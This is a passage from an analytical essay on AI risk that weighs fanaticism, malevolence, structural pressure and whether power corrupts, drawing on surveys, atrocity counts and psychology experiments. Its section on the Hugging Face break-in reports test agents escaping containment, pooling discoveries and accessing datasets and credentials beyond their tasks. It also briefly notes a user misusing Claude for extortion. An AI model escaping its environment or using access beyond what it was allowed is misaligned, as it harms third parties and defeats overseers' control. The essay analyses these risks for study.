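The group considers people most dangerous when they are certain they are right, hate outsiders and are willing to use violence. A Nazi who admitted that he might be wrong about race could change his mind, and a man who hates his neighbours but rejects violence will probably not kill them. Strong convictions alone do not make someone a fanatic. Martin Luther King held radical views for his time, but he listened to evidence, worked with people of other races and opposed violence.

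Fanaticism differs from malevolence in that a fanatic may die for the cause, while a malevolent person usually serves himself. Many followers of fanatical movements are ordinary people looking for meaning, and others conform or see a chance to get ahead. Someone can be both malevolent and fanatical. Stalin was probably highly malevolent, but he also repeatedly risked his life and went to prison for communism when it had little prospect of success.

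Althaus's group estimates that between 500 million and a billion people, 6–12% of humanity, are fanatics. The estimate rests mostly on surveys that asked whether violence in defence of a religion or cause can be justified, and the group admits that it depends on where one sets the threshold for fanaticism. Almost none of these people will ever kill anyone. Who governs matters more, and the group counts only three authoritarian states as clearly under fanatical rule: Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan. Together they have about 2% of the world's people and 0.5% of its economic output.

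### Counting the dead since 1800

Althaus's group also listed 116 episodes of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people and together killed 266 million. The ten worst killed 181 million, or 68% of the total. The group judged fanaticism a major cause of eight of the ten, including the Taiping Rebellion in China and the atrocities of Hitler, Stalin and Mao. The exceptions are the First World War, which it attributed mainly to competition between states, and King Leopold's rule of the Congo, which it attributed mainly to greed.

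They included only intentional killing and left out accidental famines and epidemics. They then sorted the deaths by the kind of regime responsible (totalitarian, authoritarian, democratic or none) and by whether the killers' motives were fanatical. Unlike an ordinary authoritarian regime, a totalitarian one tries to control what people believe and leaves them almost no private life. They counted fanaticism as a major driver if they judged it to be at least one of the few most important causes.

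The percentages they give do not match their total of 266 million. Dividing each death toll by its stated share gives the total that share implies.

| Category | Deaths | Stated share | Implied total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanatical actors | 174 million | 69% | 252 million |
| Non-fanatical actors | 40 million | 16% | 250 million |
| Totalitarian regimes | 153 million | 60% | 255 million |
| Authoritarian regimes | 76 million | 30% | 253 million |

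All four shares fit a total of about 253 million deaths, some 13 million fewer than the 266 million given for the 116 episodes. Rounding cannot explain the gap, because 174 million is 65% of 266 million, not 69%. The group may have calculated the shares from a shorter list or from different estimates of the deaths. The discrepancy barely affects their conclusion, because fanatics would still be responsible for nearly two-thirds of the total even if they caused none of the missing 13 million deaths. The fanatical and non-fanatical shares also add up to only 85%, so about 39 million deaths seem to fit neither label.

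The result depends more on judgements than on arithmetic. The group split the Second World War into three entries and says that one would also have been reasonable. A single entry would leave eight atrocities, six of them fanatical. Two more episodes would then enter the top ten, so between six and eight of the ten would be fanatical. Starting in 1800 also excludes most of the deaths from the Atlantic and Arab slave trades, each of which killed more than 15 million people.

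A more serious problem is that an atrocity can have several major drivers. The group itself writes that people and groups competed for power in essentially all of these atrocities. By the same standard, one could blame all ten on the pursuit of power, which would support those who most fear would-be rulers. The count shows that fanaticism is common among the worst mass killings, but not that it matters more than ambition.

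One reader suspected that the group had built its conclusion into the method by counting only intentional deaths. The group replied that people also kill intentionally for land, money or strategic advantage, so the count could have come out differently. That answers the objection, but a list of atrocities cannot show how often fanatical movements lead to mass killing, because it omits the movements that killed nobody.

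### Why values matter more than death tolls

Althaus and colleagues use past killings mainly as evidence of what people with power want. Disease and old age have killed far more people than fanatics have, but nobody wanted those deaths, and better technology prevents more of them every decade. If technology eventually gives people control over almost everything that happens to them, the harm that remains will depend increasingly on what powerful people want.

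Death tolls also leave out much of the harm a regime does. The group attributes a few hundred thousand deaths in recent decades to the North Korean government, which would hardly stand out in its list. Yet most of the country's 26 million people live in poverty and fear, and the government can send them to prison camps for dissent.

The group most fears that AI could make a ruler's values permanent. Past tyrannies have ended because people rebelled, foreign armies invaded or the tyrant died. The most totalitarian regimes were already good at preventing rebellion. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies overthrew the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. AI surveillance and robot soldiers could make rebellion hopeless, and advanced weapons could deter invasion. Medical advances, or a computer copy of the ruler's brain, might even keep him from dying.

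The group thinks that China's Communist Party long ago replaced Mao's fanaticism with pragmatism, though it remains authoritarian. Mao's death made that change much easier, and he could have prevented it if he had lived forever.

Making AI obedient does not remove this danger, because the AI would do exactly what its ruler wanted. A ruler with doubts might ask a superintelligence whether he was making a moral mistake, but a fanatic would regard the question as betrayal and might build an AI that only confirmed his beliefs. A greedy or ambitious ruler might also accept a bargain that left other people in peace, while a fanatic might refuse any bargain with people he considered evil.

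The argument depends on a fanatic gaining control of a superintelligence, and the group gives good reasons to think fanatics would struggle to do so. People who reject evidence make worse decisions and do worse science. The Nazis' nuclear programme failed partly because they dismissed relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics". Fanatics also find it hard to keep allies, because they regard so many people as enemies. But fanatical governments have often let their weapons scientists ignore official doctrine, and they can steal technology they are unable to develop. A fanatic might also take over a country or company that already has the technology.

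### Who would create a hell?

Althaus's group surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries to find out how many people might want their enemies to suffer for ever, and analysed the answers of the 1,084 who met its criteria for inclusion. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that, if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish evil people with extreme suffering for ever. They also answered two similar questions, about whether they wanted such a system and whether they would be willing to create one.

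People sometimes agree with a statement without thinking about it, so the survey included two checks. It asked how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and what proportion of humanity deserves to. The group included only people who rated their agreement with the statement at least 5 out of 7, answered "forever" to the first check and gave at least 1% for the second. The ranges in the table cover the three countries in each column.

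| Question | United States, United Kingdom, Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia, Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| Should we create hell if it does not exist? | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| Would you want such a system? | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| Would you create such a system? | 7–11% | 16–23% |

Religion does not explain the difference between the columns. The British and Chinese samples were both mostly atheists and agnostics, and the Pakistani sample was mostly Muslim, like the Saudi and Turkish ones.

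The percentages are less precise than they look. If the six countries contributed equally to the final sample, each had about 180 people, so 12% would be about 22 people. The margin of error for one country would be about five percentage points. The group had also excluded almost two-thirds of the people it surveyed, and those who remained may differ from the rest. They were volunteers in online surveys, and some may have clicked through quickly for the money. Translation may have changed the meaning of the questions, and many people gave contradictory answers.

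People who wanted to create hell also tended to score higher on sadism (a correlation of 0.25) and on several questions about fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37). These correlations are weak to moderate. Sadism scores account for only about 6% of the variation in people's answers about hell, so the desire for eternal punishment is not limited to sadists.

In the survey, a sizeable minority endorsed eternal torture in the abstract, even when the questions gave them several chances to say no. It is much less certain that they would carry it out. Condemning unnamed evil people on a website is easy, and many respondents might relent if they had to watch. Believers in hell have another reason to hold back, because Christianity and Islam reserve that judgement for God. Althaus's group knows of no serious theologian who has proposed that humans should create a hell, but they worry about a ruler who misreads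 his religion, or one with no religion who decides that traitors deserve eternal torture.

### Conquest without fanaticism

Several readers objected that people commit atrocities without any ideology. One pointed to the Mongols, who killed enormous numbers of people because they wanted an empire. This reader thought that preventing fanaticism would have stopped Hitler but not Genghis Khan, and that European colonisers would have conquered the Americas, Africa and Australia for material gain even if they had no particular beliefs about the people who lived there. On this view, ideology often just accompanies wars that would have happened anyway.

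Althaus's group replied that Genghis Khan may have believed heaven had destined him to rule the world. The critic found this weak, since the early Mongol Empire tolerated many religions. That tolerance is hard to reconcile with the group's definition of fanaticism, which requires hatred of people with the wrong beliefs. Because the group's count starts in 1800, it can't show whether conquerors or fanatics did more harm over all of history.

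The better reply from those who fear cruelty and fanaticism most is that conquerors and fanatics want different things from the people they defeat. A conqueror wants land, tribute and obedience, so he has no reason to torture anyone who has surrendered, and he might accept a deal. A fanatic may consider the suffering of his enemies good in itself. But the conqueror may kill just as many people, so whether he is as dangerous depends on whether one fears mass death or endless suffering more.

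Indifference can also cause immense suffering. King Leopold let millions of Congolese die for rubber, and he did not need to hate them to do so. Another reader pointed out that wild animals suffer far more in total than the victims of any atrocity, and asked why a desire to preserve nature as it is should worry us less than hatred. The group answered that people who love nature do not want animals to suffer and might welcome a way to prevent it, whereas someone who wants suffering will reject every such offer. This answer is persuasive only if someone offers nature lovers a way to prevent the suffering.

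### Killing in the name of freedom

An Indonesian critic raised the 1965–66 massacres in Indonesia, in which anti-communists killed between 500,000 and a million people with encouragement and intelligence support from Western governments. The United States presented itself at the time as the defender of freedom and democracy. The critic concluded that both obvious zealots and people who consider themselves rational and well-meaning can be dangerous.

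Althaus's group agreed that the United States bore substantial responsibility for the killings, but attributed them to fanatical anti-communism. The people behind them saw the world as a struggle between good and evil and thought that defeating communism justified anything. The group thought that liberal governments that supported the killings had betrayed liberal principles.

Others replied that communists defend communism in the same way, by saying that Stalin betrayed it. The group thinks the two cases differ in an important way, because liberal governments usually have to hide such crimes from their own courts, legislatures and newspapers, which may later expose them. Leninist parties concentrate power and suppress their opponents on principle, so their crimes are a predictable result of the system.

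That is a good argument for independent courts and a free press, but it makes the claim about fanaticism harder to test. If liberals who support a massacre count as fanatics because they supported it, no massacre could count against the theory. To avoid this, someone would have to identify the fanatics before the killing started. The group tries to do so for Hitler, Lenin and Mao, whose early writings or conduct show all three characteristics, but it offers no similar evidence about the American officials of 1965.

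### Is unequal power the real cause?

The critic who cited the Mongols thought that atrocities happen mainly because one side is much stronger than the other. The Mongols had found a very effective way of fighting, and the colonisers had better weapons than the people they conquered. On this view, relying on good rulers is a mistake because their values may change, and people can correct a ruler who no longer wants correction only if they have power themselves. The best protection is therefore to spread power widely, whatever anyone believes.

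Althaus's group replied that equal power can make war more likely, because each side may think it can win. They cited the years from about 1990 to 2015, when the United States was far stronger than any other country and wars between states were relatively rare. In their view, the values of the strongest power determine whether its dominance brings peace or genocide.

A single period of 25 years is weak evidence, because it was unusual in many other ways, including the recent end of the Cold War and the number of democracies. The evidence also concerns wars between states, while many of the worst atrocities happen to people who cannot fight back, including a government's own citizens. But the group is right that inequality alone doesn't make the strong attack the weak. An atrocity requires both ability and motive, so removing either would prevent it.

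The critic's remedy doesn't require anyone to judge what rulers secretly want, which is especially useful if the most dangerous people can pass any test. But it would not protect everyone. Like Amodei, the group fears a world where several powers have advanced AI and some oppress their own people. Fanatics might permanently control one of the smaller powers, much as the Kim family controls North Korea, if the others decided intervening was too dangerous.

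## The case that motives matter little

Some writers think planners can largely ignore motives. One argument is that nobody will control a superintelligence, so its owner's wishes will not affect the outcome. Another is that carelessness, error and competition can cause a catastrophe that nobody wants. A third is that nobody can reliably tell beforehand who will do harm, so planners should limit what people can do and build defences that work against anyone.

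People who accept one of these arguments often reject another. Someone who expects a superintelligence to escape all human control sees little value in better email filters, and people who trust such defences probably think the danger of losing control is exaggerated.

### Owners without control

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the argument about control in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they think that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, an answer on the book's website, argues that it would not help if well-meaning people built it first, because current methods do not produce AI that does what its operators intend, and an AI does not pick up good values from being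 near good people. Engineers would normally solve such a problem by trial and error, but one error with a superintelligence could kill everyone. The operators at Chernobyl had a well-understood reactor and a safety manual, which they neglected, while AI developers have neither.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares making superintelligent AI safe to landing a spacecraft on Mars. Adler explains in a review of the book that engineers can only approximate Martian conditions in their tests, and that the Mars Polar Lander seems to have crashed because they did not anticipate everything it would meet. Likewise, an AI that behaved well while people could still correct it might behave differently once they couldn't.

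On this view, a tyrant and a philanthropist who each built a superintelligence would get the same result. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, joked that we should be delighted if "Dr. Evil" managed to use a superintelligence, because that would mean somebody could control it. The essay suggests worrying instead about a race between "Dr. Amoral" and "Dr. Good", who understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity. The builder's character still matters in that race, but because of how cautious he is, not whether he wants to hurt anyone.

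How unlikely must control be before motives stop mattering? Let $c$ be the chance that the owner keeps control, $u$ the chance of a catastrophe if he loses it, and $h$ the chance of a catastrophe if he keeps it. The total risk is

$$R = (1 - c)u + ch$$

Only $h$ depends on what the owner wants. Suppose, for illustration, that $h$ is 80% for a malicious owner and 5% for a well-meaning one, so that their total risks differ by $0.75c$. If the chance of control is 1%, replacing the malicious owner with the well-meaning one lowers the risk by 0.75 percentage points. If the chance is 50%, it lowers the risk by 37.5 points. The argument therefore holds only if control is almost impossible. If control is merely unlikely, the owner's aims still make a large difference.

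People may also control an AI partially or temporarily. The extortionist of 2025 got Claude to do much of what he wanted, and a president might complete a coup with obedient systems years before anyone built one that could escape his control. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that people could misuse advanced AI at many stages of its development, including long after it first matches human abilities. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the power a superintelligence would confer, whether or not it goes rogue. He thinks many people have wrongly dismissed this danger because they find a rogue AI implausible.

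Even if nobody can control a superintelligence, motives affect whether anyone builds one. Yudkowsky and Soares want world leaders to stop its development, and they think leaders would do so if they understood the danger. That danger should persuade a leader who wants to live, but it gives someone who wants everyone dead a reason to build it.

Lawfare's review of the book identifies three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: how hard it is to make AI do what people intend, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Progress on the first would count against their argument. For example, developers might learn to predict from an AI's inner workings how it will behave in untested situations, and find that more capable systems disobey less often. Yudkowsky and Soares could still reply that such tests only approximate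 the real conditions. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists a critique titled "Unfalsifiable stories of doom". The complaint is partly justified, because only a superintelligence that stayed under control would refute them outright, and they think nobody should risk building one.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks when AI agents in the test escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models had reduced safeguards and acted against the goals of their assigned tasks. The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control* reports that some of those tasks were effectively impossible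 to complete as intended.

At first, outsiders had to rely on what the companies disclosed. In *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, Forlini (2026) quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who wanted OpenAI to share far more so that others could learn from the incident. In August, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published its own investigation. The Indian Express reports that agents meant to work separately had divided up the work and shared their discoveries. METR found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

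The damage was limited. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July (Dubach, 2026, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*). The agents reached five customer datasets, internal credentials and a database. Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes to the software it supplied to users, though Dubach warns that this does not rule out other access.

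A person who did this would face a criminal investigation, but nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted it to happen. The incident is strong evidence that AI can do serious harm without a malicious user, but weaker evidence that it can cause a catastrophe that way, since nobody died and Hugging Face recovered.

It is also unclear how much the incident supports Yudkowsky and Soares. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (September 2026), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe two interpretations. Many AI safety researchers see a failure to give AI the right goals, which they expect to become more dangerous as agents improve. Many security practitioners see a company that neglected basic precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor think that known methods would have prevented the break-in, but that keeping control of more capable agents will require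 further research and investment. If they are right, OpenAI lost control more because it was careless than because control was impossible. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but adds that software doesn't need to be autonomous to do terrible damage.

### Pressure without malice

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argue in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that people who divide AI risks into misuse and accidents look only at the last step before the harm. They see a criminal who misused the technology or a machine that failed, and miss the pressures that made the harm likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call the danger from these pressures structural risk.

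Their historical example is the outbreak of the First World War. European armies depended on railways with interlocking timetables, so governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Some historians think this helped turn a crisis into a huge war, though others dispute it. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. AI might create similar pressure if it helped one state locate another's nuclear missiles and submarines. A government that feared losing its weapons might then strike first in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself.

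The same thing can happen inside a company. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person it had detected early enough to brake for. Engineers had switched off the car's emergency braking. They feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing their unit. If Uber had dismissed one of these engineers, the replacement would have faced the same pressure.

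Commercial pressure on AI companies is only part of the problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines AI races to include competition between states, and one of the experts observes that races also lead companies to lobby for weaker regulation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats racing as an amplifier that makes other dangers worse, whatever a particular AI system can do. *Against racing to AGI* describes a slower process in which every system does exactly what its user wants. Companies and governments that hand decisions to AI outperform those that don't, so the others follow, until people have little influence over how their societies work.

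The self-driving industry suggests that competitive pressure still leaves individuals with a real choice. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare competing companies. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. This counts against any claim that competition forces everyone to be reckless. But the same essay describes social media as a case where competition did encourage companies to neglect safety. Car crashes are easy to blame on a manufacturer, and regulators can take away its licence, while researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does.

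The structural argument will look weaker if companies under equal pressure have very different safety records depending on who runs them, and stronger if new leaders keep making the same choices as their predecessors.

### Five routes to extinction

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to the death of all or nearly all humans by who, if anyone, intends to kill. It illustrates each of the five routes with a story. The table's last column adds whether any person in the story wants everyone dead.

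| Who intends to kill | What happens in the story | Does a person want everyone dead? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Machines dominate the economy, farming stops being profitable, and people starve | No |
| States | Automated defences turn border clashes into a world war | No |
| An institution | A robotics company at war with governments spreads a disease and tries to bargain with the vaccine | No |
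| Individuals | Small groups plan and carry out a worldwide attack | Yes |
| An AI system | AI systems that no longer need people use them as raw material | No |

Three of the five routes require a human intention to kill, but only one of the stories includes people who want humanity to die out. Critch and Tsimerman count an extinction as intentional even if the killers meant to kill only some people. They compare this to the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which someone who tries to murder one person and kills many others is guilty of murdering them too. A planner who watched only for people who want to kill everyone would miss four of the five stories.

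This is good support for the claim that extinction can happen without anyone wanting it, but it doesn't show that motives matter little. The leaders in the story about states tighten their automated defences to look tough and won't loosen them for fear of looking weak. The robotics company's executives fear for their lives and freedom. Different motives might have led to different decisions. Critch and Tsimerman also write that each route needs different preventive measures, so a planner still has to ask who might intend to kill. The stories are illustrations, so counting them doesn't show which route is most likely.

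Malicious people will also take risks that careless people avoid. A company that accidentally started an epidemic would presumably warn the authorities and help stop it, whereas someone who started it on purpose would hide the cause and might start another. This difference matters especially for extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that people live in many places and conditions, so anyone who predicts extinction must explain why nobody intervenes, adapts or survives. One possible explanation is that an attacker pursues the survivors, which would not happen through carelessness alone.

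Suppose a disaster requires four safeguards to fail, and each fails independently one time in ten. One careless mistake in 10,000 would get past all four. An attacker who could disable two of them would succeed one time in 100, so mistakes would have to be 100 times as common as attacks to cause as many disasters. They may well be, since Torres thought that far more people would cause a catastrophe by error than on purpose. The comparison depends on how common mistakes and attacks are and how many safeguards an attacker can defeat. If investigations of near-disasters usually found that someone had deliberately removed the safeguards, that would count against the view that error is the main danger.

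### Defences that work against anyone

Some planners prefer not to rely on guessing people's motives, since dangerous people can often hide them. *AI as Normal Technology* extends this argument to AI models. An attacker who wants to trick an employee might ask a model for a persuasive email without revealing the rest of the plan, and nothing in the request would show whether the email was for marketing or fraud. Extensive access to people's personal information could help a model judge their intentions, but it would also create new ways to steal that information.

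Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want to put the main defences where an attack would do damage. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training can stop a fraudulent message whoever wrote it. Suppliers can screen orders for dangerous biological materials whether or not the buyer used AI. Many of these defences would also work against a misaligned AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly examines how to reduce harm once a given capability exists and has spread to certain people. It covers unintended harm and loss of control as well as misuse.

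Supporters of this approach disagree about whether to limit AI capabilities as well. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning efforts to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They argue that the knowledge needed to build it is already widespread, and that a world that relied on such limits would be unprepared when they failed. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) warns against a future controlled by a small group of unelected people as well as one controlled by AI, and argues that any restrictions should therefore address specific, measurable risks. Restricting AI to a few people makes their motives more important, because everyone else has to trust them.

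In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan answered the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view that AI would change the economy slowly but did not share their optimism about safety. They explained that these are separate arguments. A business has to reorganise its work before it benefits much from AI, but an attacker can use a new capability immediately. The danger from misuse therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from new capabilities.

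As evidence that defenders can keep up, Kapoor and Narayanan cite freely available automated tools that have long found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders used these tools to fix the flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. They think restricting access may help briefly, but would gain a few months at most before open-weight models caught up.

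After the break-in at Hugging Face, they argued that AI companies should be legally liable for what their agents do, and called for standards on how those companies organise their safety work. Liability doesn't require a court to prove malice, but its effect still depends on motive. It influences companies because they want to keep their money, and would do little to restrain someone who expected to overthrow the court.

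### Telling insiders from outsiders

A defence that ignores motive is also weaker against people who already have access. An email filter can block a stranger who impersonates a finance director, but it can't stop the real finance director from stealing. Similarly, inspecting an AI system for secret loyalties won't help if the engineer who inspects it wants to insert one. Requiring a second person's approval helps even if nobody knows what the first person wants. But it works only if the second person doesn't want the same thing, so whoever chooses the pair still has to think about motives.

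Motive also affects which defences are useful against outsiders. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) recommends checking customers' identities and detecting malicious use when harm is intended, but better accountability and investigation of failures when it isn't. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends deterring superpowers but keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists altogether.

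The argument for ignoring motives would be weaker if organisations could predict who would betray them. To test this fairly, researchers could vet employees, record the predictions, and check years later whether the people who scored worst were much more likely to have abused their access. The group would have to be large, because serious betrayals are rare.

The case for relying on defence would also be weaker if attackers kept succeeding against well-protected targets. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that some future technologies may be much easier to turn into weapons than to defend against. For cyberattacks, a sign of this would be more frequent and damaging break-ins at organisations that already use the best AI to find their own weaknesses. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to restricting these capabilities depends on defenders keeping their advantage. If attackers gained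 the advantage, the case for restricting access would be stronger, and someone would have to decide whom to trust with access.

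## Does power corrupt people, or do the corrupt seek power?

Anyone who restricts access to a superintelligence has to trust somebody with it. Even a well-chosen person may not stay trustworthy if power makes people worse, but if power only attracts bad people, a decent person who never sought it might be safe to trust.

The historian Lord Acton wrote "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely" on 5 April 1887, in a letter in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*. He was arguing about how to write history with another historian, Mandell Creighton, who had written mildly about the medieval popes who ran the Inquisition. Acton accused Creighton of presuming that popes and kings did no wrong. He wanted historians to presume the opposite, and more strongly the more power a person had. Acton thought historians had to hold such people responsible because no court could try them.

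Acton went on to say that great men are "almost always bad men", even when they have influence but no authority, and that authority makes them worse. His examples can't show how much of a ruler's badness came from authority and how much was there before, because he chose rulers such as Elizabeth I and William III for crimes he attributed to them and did not compare them with people who never held power.

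### Three meanings of one sentence

Suppose a kind and conscientious engineer unexpectedly gets sole control of a superintelligence. If power corrupts people, she will begin well and get worse, so her good record will be little reassurance.

If power only reveals what people are like, an engineer who gains control of a superintelligent AI will do what she would always have done if nobody could stop her. Her kindness will last if it is genuine, but it may disappear within days if it depended on fear of other people's disapproval. Nobody, perhaps not even the engineer, can be sure beforehand which it is.

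If power attracts the worst people, an engineer who comes to power without seeking it may govern well. But people like her will seldom gain power, because ruthless people will compete harder for it.

Power could attract bad people, make people worse, and also reveal faults they already had. Researchers can test the first claim by comparing people who want power with people who don't, before anyone has it. They can test the other two by assigning power at random, so that ambition doesn't affect who gets it. But random assignment doesn't show whether power changed people or revealed what they were already like, because both claims predict that some people will behave worse once they have power.

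### Supervisors who could cut pay

*Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"*, an undergraduate thesis by MacLellan (2013), describes an early experiment that the psychologist David Kipnis published in 1972. Kipnis had 28 business students supervise workers in a simulated company. He told half of them that they had powers such as raising or cutting pay and transferring workers. These supervisors tried to influence their workers 198 times and relied on persuasion in only 32 of those attempts (16%). The supervisors without such powers relied on persuasion every time.

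That comparison is less striking than it looks, because the second group could use only persuasion. Offering a raise is also not corrupt. Kipnis's findings about attitudes are more relevant. Supervisors with powers rated their workers lower and were less likely to think the workers were self-motivated. Only 35% of them wanted to meet a worker for a coffee or a coke, compared with 79% of the other supervisors. If the groups were the same size, those percentages represent five people and eleven people.

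These results suggest one way power could make someone contemptuous of others, even if they weren't at first. A supervisor who pays for extra effort may conclude that the worker cares only about money. A ruler whose subjects obey because machines are watching them might likewise conclude that they would never behave well by choice.

MacLellan searched for a published replication of Kipnis's experiment and asked specialists, but had found none by 2013. He tried to replicate it himself, with only seven participants. He reported that supervisors used their powers in two of 28 attempts, but this count leaves out raises, which every supervisor with powers offered. His experiment was too small, and his method of counting too different, to contradict Kipnis. MacLellan also points out that Kipnis tested only business students, and that in a 1973 study business students scored higher than working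 managers on a test of Machiavellianism.

### Leaders who could pay themselves

In the first experiment of *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues randomly chose 162 of 478 students at a Swiss business school to be leaders. Each leader made one anonymous decision about how to divide points with followers in the same room, and the researchers exchanged the points for cash.

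A leader could keep the standard division, give up 10 points so that the followers gained more than 10, or selfishly take an extra 50 points, which made the followers lose 60 in total. The researchers varied power by giving leaders either one follower or three, and by giving some leaders a fourth option, to take 150 points while the followers lost 180. The table shows the estimated chance that a leader made a selfish choice.

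| | One follower | Three followers |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the 150-point option** | 39% | 61% |
| **With the 150-point option** | 59% | 78% |

In the second experiment, 168 leaders made 15 decisions each. The researchers first asked all the participants what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3% chose the selfish option, and the leaders learned this result before they began. After five rounds, 72 of the leaders got two more followers, and after ten rounds they could also choose the 150-point option.

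Many leaders then broke the rule they had just endorsed, and more power made such breaches more common. Among those who had rejected the selfish option, 81% of the leaders with extra power took a selfish option at least once in the last ten rounds, compared with 53% of the low-power leaders, who still had one follower and no extra option.

But did power change these people? Bendahan and colleagues describe a leader's satisfaction with this formula:

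$$U(x) = L + lx - c(p)\max(x - n, 0)$$

Here $L$ is what the leader has at the start, $x$ is how far the leader goes in taking from others, and $l$ is the gain from each step. The norm $n$ is the most that other people consider justified. Each step beyond it has a psychological cost $c(p)$, which falls as the leader's power $p$ rises. In this model, a leader who refuses a small breach of the norm would also refuse a large one, because each further step brings the same gain and the same psychological cost. The leader would decide differently only if that cost fell.

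Real guilt may work differently. Suppose a leader feels as bad about breaking the rule as she would about losing 100 points, however much she takes. She will refuse to break it for 50 points but agree to break it for 150. Her conscience hasn't changed, but the larger gain outweighs her guilt.

Extra followers raise a similar problem. When a leader takes 50 points, a single follower loses 60, while three followers lose only 20 each. A leader may find it easier to take a little from several people than a lot from one.

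The timing of the selfish choices in the second experiment gives some support to the idea that leaders act selfishly once the reward is large enough. The estimated probability that a leader chose selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% when the only change was extra followers, an increase that could be due to chance. It then rose to 39% when the larger prize was introduced. Among leaders whose power stayed the same, the probability was 14%, 13% and 15% across the three stages, so making the same decision repeatedly did not make them more selfish.

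*Does power corrupt the mind?* (Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, 2019) provides better evidence that power changes people. The study also varied how many followers and options leaders had, but it examined how they reasoned about moral issues. Leaders with more followers reasoned in a less principled way. A larger prize cannot easily explain that, although people may change their reasoning to excuse what they already want to do.

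### Does a good character protect anyone?

*Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment on moral identity, which is how much being a moral person matters to someone's sense of self. Feeling powerful was associated with more selfishness in people with a weak moral identity and less in people with a strong one. This supports the claim that power reveals character, and suggests that power can make some people behave better.

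Bendahan and colleagues found less protection from honesty than DeCelles and colleagues found from moral identity. Leaders who scored higher for honesty on a personality questionnaire made fewer selfish choices at first, but extra power corrupted them about as much as it did the others. The difference between the two traits may explain some of the disagreement. DeCelles and colleagues also studied the feeling of power, while Bendahan's leaders controlled other people's pay.

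Feeling powerful and having power do not always have the same effect. Mead (2018) notes that people who recalled a time when they had power reported higher self-esteem, but people who got actual power over a group task did not. Sturm and Antonakis (2014), in *Interpersonal Power*, criticise experiments that only ask people to imagine or remember power, because participants may guess what the researchers expect and act accordingly. Bendahan's result therefore deserves more weight than an experiment based on memories, although it comes from students at one business school.

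Other work suggests that people differ in how they use power. MacLellan describes an experiment in which students divided work between themselves and absent partners. Those who saw relationships as exchanges gave the partners more of the work, while those who felt responsible for others took more of it themselves. In *Being the boss is not always good*, Foulk (2018) reports that employees who felt powerful were more likely to treat others abusively, but that the effect was weaker in those who valued getting along with people.

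Power may do the most damage to the people who want it most. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* summarises Mead's research, in which giving people power made them feel more entitled to exploit others, especially if they were the kind who want power. Mead used testosterone to study who misuses power, though it is at best an indirect measure of ambition. Bendahan and colleagues likewise found that extra power affected leaders with high testosterone more than twice as much as those with low testosterone. If these results are right, a contest for power selects the people whom power will change most.

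### The Stanford prison experiment

In 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned healthy students to be prisoners or guards in a makeshift prison at Stanford University. The guards made prisoners do push-ups, denied them the toilet and forced them to sleep on concrete. Zimbardo stopped the planned two-week experiment after six days. He concluded that ordinary people can become tyrants if they get too much power.

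Scientific American's *An Important but Rarely Discussed Lesson of the Stanford Prison Experiment* disputes this conclusion. The small group of young men who took part could not represent the full range of human personalities, and power does not corrupt everyone equally. The article also mentions the journalist Maria Konnikova's view that the experiment shows how institutions and people's expectations shape behaviour. For example, a student who thinks guards are supposed to be harsh may be harsh to fit the role.
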